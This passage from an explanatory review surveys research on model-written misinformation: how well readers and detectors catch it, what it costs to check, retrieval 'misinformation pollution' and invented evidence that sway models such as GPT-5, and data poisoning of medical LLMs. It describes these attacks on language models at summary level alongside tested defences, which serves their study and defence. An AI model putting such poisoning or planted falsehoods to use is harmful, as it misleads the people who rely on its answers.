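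*What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* also removed one input at a time. Macro-precision fell by an average of 13.4 points without the picture, with the largest loss on MiRAGeNews (21.7 points), and by 4.8 without the text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 result, in which text-only detectors did better, because the 2023 text-only detector trained on text alone, while the 2026 detector trained with both inputs and lost one only during the test. Its precision may have fallen because it hadn't been trained on incomplete inputs, rather than because the missing input held useful evidence. Reliance on the picture also isn't proof that a detector compares it with the caption, since the picture alone can show signs of having been generated.

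The small Google model's results in CORE suggest that a few hundred examples from the target collection may recover some of the loss, but the collections in that test all contain manufactured samples.

The same experiment with real captions would be more informative, but VERITE has only 338 miscaptioned images, and any used for training can't be used for testing. VeriTaS, the collection built from published fact-checks, may eventually make the experiment practical. Rothermel and colleagues add new claims to it automatically every quarter, so a team could train a detector on model-written captions plus a few hundred older claims and test it on claims that appeared later. Comparing that detector with one trained only on the older claims would show how much the model-written captions contributed.

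## What harm model-written misinformation can do outside the study

A false caption does no harm while it stays in a test set. But if the one about residents jeering Mayor Ilse Brandt turned up on X, readers might believe it, and a chatbot that searches the web might repeat it. The person who posted it might have copied it from a research dataset or made it with a published method. Researchers have tested in experiments whether readers believe false text like this and whether chatbots repeat it, but the risk of someone misusing research data or methods is still mostly a matter of judgement.

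### Can readers tell?

A model can make a falsehood harder to spot without changing its meaning. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) took false news stories written by people and had ChatGPT paraphrase each story, rewrite it in a more convincing style, or expand its opening sentences into a new article. Ten online workers read political stories and labelled each factual or nonfactual without looking anything up. GPT-4 did the same for stories about politics, celebrities and Covid-19. The table shows the percentage of false stories that the workers and GPT-4 recognised as false.

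| Version of the story | Workers, politics | GPT-4, politics | GPT-4, celebrities | GPT-4, Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7 | 48.6 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
| Paraphrased | 38.4 | 41.7 | 4.6 | 47.3 |
| Rewritten to convince | 24.2 | 34.8 | 5.3 | 46.5 |
| Expanded from the opening | 21.4 | 22.0 | 5.1 | 27.5 |

The workers did almost as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, so ChatGPT's wording made little difference by itself. They did much worse when ChatGPT was asked for a convincing story in a serious, calm style, and worst when it was asked only to write a piece of news from the opening. So a falsehood can become harder to spot even when ChatGPT isn't told to be convincing. But a sentiment reversal involves neither request, and a melodramatic one, like the caption about Marty Hahne's rabbit, may put readers on their guard.

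Nine of the ten workers did worse on the convincing rewrites than on the human-written stories, and all ten did worse on the expanded ones, so chance differences between workers are unlikely to explain the results. But the significance test compares the ten workers' averages and doesn't account for which 50 rewritten stories they read.

A bigger problem is that every story was false, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that people accept more falsehoods when ChatGPT has rewritten or expanded them in these ways, but they might accept more true stories too. Chen and Shu would have needed true stories rewritten in the same way to find out whether the rewriting makes people worse at telling true stories from false ones.

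GPT-4's results on politics and Covid-19 seem to contradict those of Su and colleagues, whose detectors caught nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes but far fewer human-written ones. This is probably because those detectors were trained on labelled examples of ChatGPT's writing, while GPT-4 was given none. GPT-4 did better when it reasoned step by step, but it still caught only 53.6% of the convincing political rewrites, compared with 62.6% of the originals. These results are from 2023, and current models may do much better.

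In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 invent evidence for false claims. Domain experts judged 89.5% of it credible and gave it an average of 3.79 on a five-point scale. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to false health claims, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember. These findings don't show how many people would change their minds or their behaviour, since credible-looking evidence can still fail to persuade.

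### What it costs to check

A reader who distrusts a story still has to find out whether it is true. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of checking a story with the cost of writing it. They requested a misleading article for each of 5,880 combinations of model, prompting method, topic and task. In half of them, the model invented an article about a topic, and in the other half it distorted a true article, which is closer to rewriting a caption. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then checked the articles using web searches.

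A usable article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mostly because the cost of writing varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article.

These figures leave out failed attempts and refusals, which make each usable article somewhat more expensive, but a professional fact-checker would also cost far more than 18 cents. The study has no human-written falsehoods for comparison, so it can't show that model-written ones take more work to check. Lies were presumably easier to tell than to disprove long before language models, but a person can now produce many more of them for a few dollars, while the number of fact-checking projects is falling.

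Huang and colleagues also combine the amount of usable text and the apparent difficulty of checking it into one score:

VEX = SR × NR × average(D₁, …, D₅).

SR is the share of attempts that produce a valid article, and NR is the share that the model doesn't refuse. The five D values rate how many checkable claims the article contains, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources look, how closely it resembles real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify. All the terms run from 0 to 1.

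The VEX score measures the total burden on checkers rather than the difficulty of a single article (D). For invented articles, the prompting method with the highest ratings had an average D of 0.76 but a VEX score of only 0.28, because models refused about half the requests. Another method had an average D of 0.70 and a VEX score of 0.69, because it almost always worked. D is therefore more relevant to a fact-checker assessing one article, and VEX to a platform that expects thousands.

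The team calibrated GPT-5.2 on articles that two of the researchers had scored, then had it assign the ratings. It rated only how difficult each article looked. There is some evidence that these ratings were sound, since articles that looked hard to verify also tended to contain more claims for which the checking model found too little evidence.

The invented articles are hard to check partly because they mix real institutions with made-up people. Depending on the model, 52% to about 90% of the institutions were real, compared with 5% to 36% of the people and 2% to 6% of the contact details. A checker can quickly confirm that the Federal Reserve exists, but will find it much harder to establish that nobody there said what the article reports. The contact details are a better place to start, because the models kept reusing the same few patterns for invented phone numbers.

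The checking model found support for about 96% of the claims in the true articles. In the distorted versions, it found support for between 24.9% and 82.7%, depending on the prompting method. An article with 82.7% of its claims still supported may be especially deceptive, or it may hardly mislead anyone.

### When another model reads it

Misinformation can mislead chatbots as well as people. Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on what they find, so a false document can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given a correct one. A survey by Wei and colleagues found comparatively little research on how misinformation affects language models, though the amount is growing.

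Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tested how model-written misinformation affects question-answering systems in which one program retrieves passages from a large collection and another reads them and gives an answer. The team used 1,500 questions about Wikipedia and 1,534 about Covid-19 news. GPT-3.5 wrote one false document for each question, and the team added these documents to the collection, which they call misinformation pollution.

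When the documents were deliberately false, the systems lost between 14% and 87% of their original scores. In the setting most like caption rewriting, GPT-3.5 changed as little as possible in a true article to make it support a wrong answer. With one of the two reading programs, this lowered scores by 14% to 22%. The best system, for example, fell from 49.7% to 42.8% correct on the Wikipedia questions. Text written to sway the machine, with no attempt to look like an article, lowered scores with the same reading program by 39% to 69%.

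Every question in the test had a false document written especially for it. The false passages made up at most about 0.1% of the collection, but that small share doesn't by itself show that the systems are fragile. If someone scattered the same number of falsehoods at random across Wikipedia, most questions would not be affected. The experiment shows how well a targeted falsehood works once it is in the collection, but much less about what a general rise in model-written text would do.

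Model-written misinformation did some damage even when no one intended to deceive. When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for background on each question, its mistakes lowered the best system's score by 5% on the Wikipedia questions and 15% on the Covid-19 ones. As defences, they tried detecting false passages, warning the reading model about them, and taking a vote among several readings. All three showed promise but had drawbacks.

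Wan and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using 4,800 false claims that ranged from blatant errors to subtle distortions of real news articles. Each model rated how strongly it believed a claim, from 1 to 5, first without evidence and then with the invented evidence. On the subtle claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Its advice also changed in 29% of 800 cases, often from cautious suggestions to riskier ones. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers, and comparing two answers given without evidence would show how much.

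Belief scores rose by an average of 93% across all the models. Percentages describe such a scale poorly because they depend on where the numbering starts. GPT-5's score on the subtle claims rose by 102% on a scale from 1 to 5, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give a rise of 210%. It is clearer to say that GPT-5's score rose about two points on a five-point scale, from disbelief to belief.

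With first drafts of the evidence, GPT-5's score on the subtle claims was 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence at all. After GPT-4.1 revised the evidence once, the score rose to 3.57. Crude fabrications may therefore not help a forger. Reasoning didn't protect the models. Qwen-turbo's belief scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on than with it off.

The models' responses may still have been reasonable, because a claim is more credible when several apparently independent sources support it and nothing contradicts it. A harder and fairer test would mix the invented evidence with genuine reports and measure which has more influence on the model's answers.

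Wan and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model describes the apparent intent behind each piece of evidence, and this description is placed before the evidence as a warning. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's score on the subtle claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognise the tricks, and warnings written by GPT-5 lowered the score only to 3.37. In the main experiments, Wan and colleagues used the warnings only on invented evidence. A warning that made models suspicious of everything would look just as successful, so the defence also needs testing on true claims with honest evidence.

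### False text in training data

A model can also learn falsehoods during training, in which case there is no document to remove. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used training collection, with false medical text. TechSpot reports that GPT-3.5 wrote this text. The experiments covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication.

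Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to make medical errors even when false text made up only 0.001% of the tokens. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at that level contained incorrect information, but this means little without the error rate of an unaltered model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a more useful figure, a 4.8% rise in harmful answers. The effect is modest, but the altered models matched the others on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the increase.

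Research datasets such as *MFC-Bench* and MDSM seem unlikely to do lasting damage of this kind if a company accidentally collects them along with the rest of the web, though nobody has tested this. At about 30 tokens each, the 1,000 captions that GPT-4 rewrote for *MFC-Bench* total 30,000 tokens, or 0.000003% of a trillion-token training set. That is less than 1/300 of the share Alber and colleagues tested. All the texts in MDSM, the much larger collection by Zhang and colleagues, would make up about 0.001%, but not all of them are false, and they are spread over many people and events.

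*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes having experts screen whole training sets as impractical and far too expensive. Alber and colleagues instead checked their models' answers against a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Their published F1 score of 85.7% implies that about a fifth of the warnings were false alarms. This approach suits medicine, where a database can record which drug treats which disease, but there is no comparable database for events such as whether a crowd cheered or jeered outside a library.

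### Releasing the data or the method

Other researchers can only check a dataset if they can see it. The audit that found the length cue in SugarCrepe needed the captions, and so would counting how many of the rewritten captions in *MFC-Bench* are actually false. If a team reports that a detector catches 90% of its fakes but doesn't release them, other researchers can't tell whether the fakes were any good.

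Chen and Shu add that publishing their methods mainly helps the public understand the danger, because the methods are easy to carry out and people have probably used them already. This argument is convincing for a one-sentence request to change a caption, but less so for a refined procedure like the one Wan and colleagues built, whose revised evidence swayed GPT-5 when first drafts had not. The published details of such a procedure could help a forger more than an ordinary request to a chatbot would.

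Research teams have taken quite different precautions.

| Team or dataset | Data | Method | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shu | Public | Prompts printed | Discussion of countermeasures |
| Pan and colleagues | Public | Code public, instructions printed | Tests of three defences |
| *MFC-Bench* | Public | Rewriting requests described, not quoted | Condemns misuse, calls for human moderation |
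| Zhang and colleagues (MDSM) | Vetted researchers who sign an agreement | Prompts and pipeline withheld | Watermarked images |
| Huang and colleagues | Controlled release promised | Code public | Topics without names, contact details masked |
| Wan and colleagues | Controlled, research-only access planned | Prompts printed | Advises leaving final decisions to human experts |

Restricting the data while printing the prompts, as in the last row, seems backwards. The prompts are more dangerous because they can produce new false claims, whereas old ones are of limited use to someone who wants to mislead people about tomorrow's news. Zhang and colleagues restrict both, which is more consistent but makes their labels harder to check.

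Neutral topics can still lead to harmful output. Huang and colleagues removed people, institutions and countries from their topics, but the models still named real ones, including Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve. Kanaan and colleagues avoided some of this risk by attributing their false notices to fictional organisations, but this doesn't work for captions on real news photographs.

Labels are mainly useful to honest users. Each article by Huang and colleagues comes with a separate field that states its central false or misleading claim, and the distorted articles also come with a list of what the model changed. These labels make an article easy to debunk if it circulates outside the study with them attached. But someone who wants to mislead people will copy the article without them, and a caption in a spreadsheet can be copied without its label in the same way. A watermark on an image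 is harder to lose by accident.

*MFC-Bench* is concerned less with copied captions than with forgers who study what detectors miss and write misinformation to match. Its ethics statement condemns this and says that "human moderation is essential" to prevent it. That advises platforms but doesn't limit who can download the data. Its success also depends on who the moderators are, since the workers in the 2023 experiment missed about three quarters of the convincing rewrites. Moderators would need training and time to look things up, which would make checking expensive again.

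None of the teams in the table documents anyone using a released research dataset to spread falsehoods, but this is only weak evidence that release is safe. The teams set out to build or test things rather than to trace misuse, and a copied caption would carry no sign of its source. Still, a forger who can get fresh text from a model for about a cent has little reason to search through research data.

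A team that is still worried could release part of its data and keep the rest on its own server, where others could submit detectors for testing. Outsiders could then check the public part for bad labels and style cues, and forgers would find it harder to practise on the hidden part.

### The people who have to read it

People who check these datasets have to read a lot of false and sometimes upsetting material. The *MFC-Bench* team required its human evaluators to acknowledge beforehand that they might see uncomfortable content. It limited how much they evaluated each week, encouraged a light daily workload, and advised them to stop if they felt overwhelmed. It also checked on them regularly.

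Such limits affect how much a team can verify. Reading all 1,000 rewritten captions would take one person a full working day, which the rules discourage. At an hour a day, it would take more than a week and a half of working days. Teams that want people to read every sample need to schedule that time, or they will be tempted to cut the checking or the breaks.

Huang and colleagues did all their annotation themselves, under ethics approvals from two Australian universities. This spared outside workers from reading the articles, but the people who judged the articles had also designed the study. Chen and Shu hired ten outside workers, each of whom read about 650 false stories, going by the published sample sizes. In their ethics statement, they discuss publication but not the workers.

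Evaluators risk being misled as well as distressed. Those workers failed to recognise most of the false stories, so some may have gone away believing a few of them. The rules in *MFC-Bench* don't cover this, but the remedy is easy. The researchers already have a list of which items are false, and they can give it to the evaluators when the work is done.
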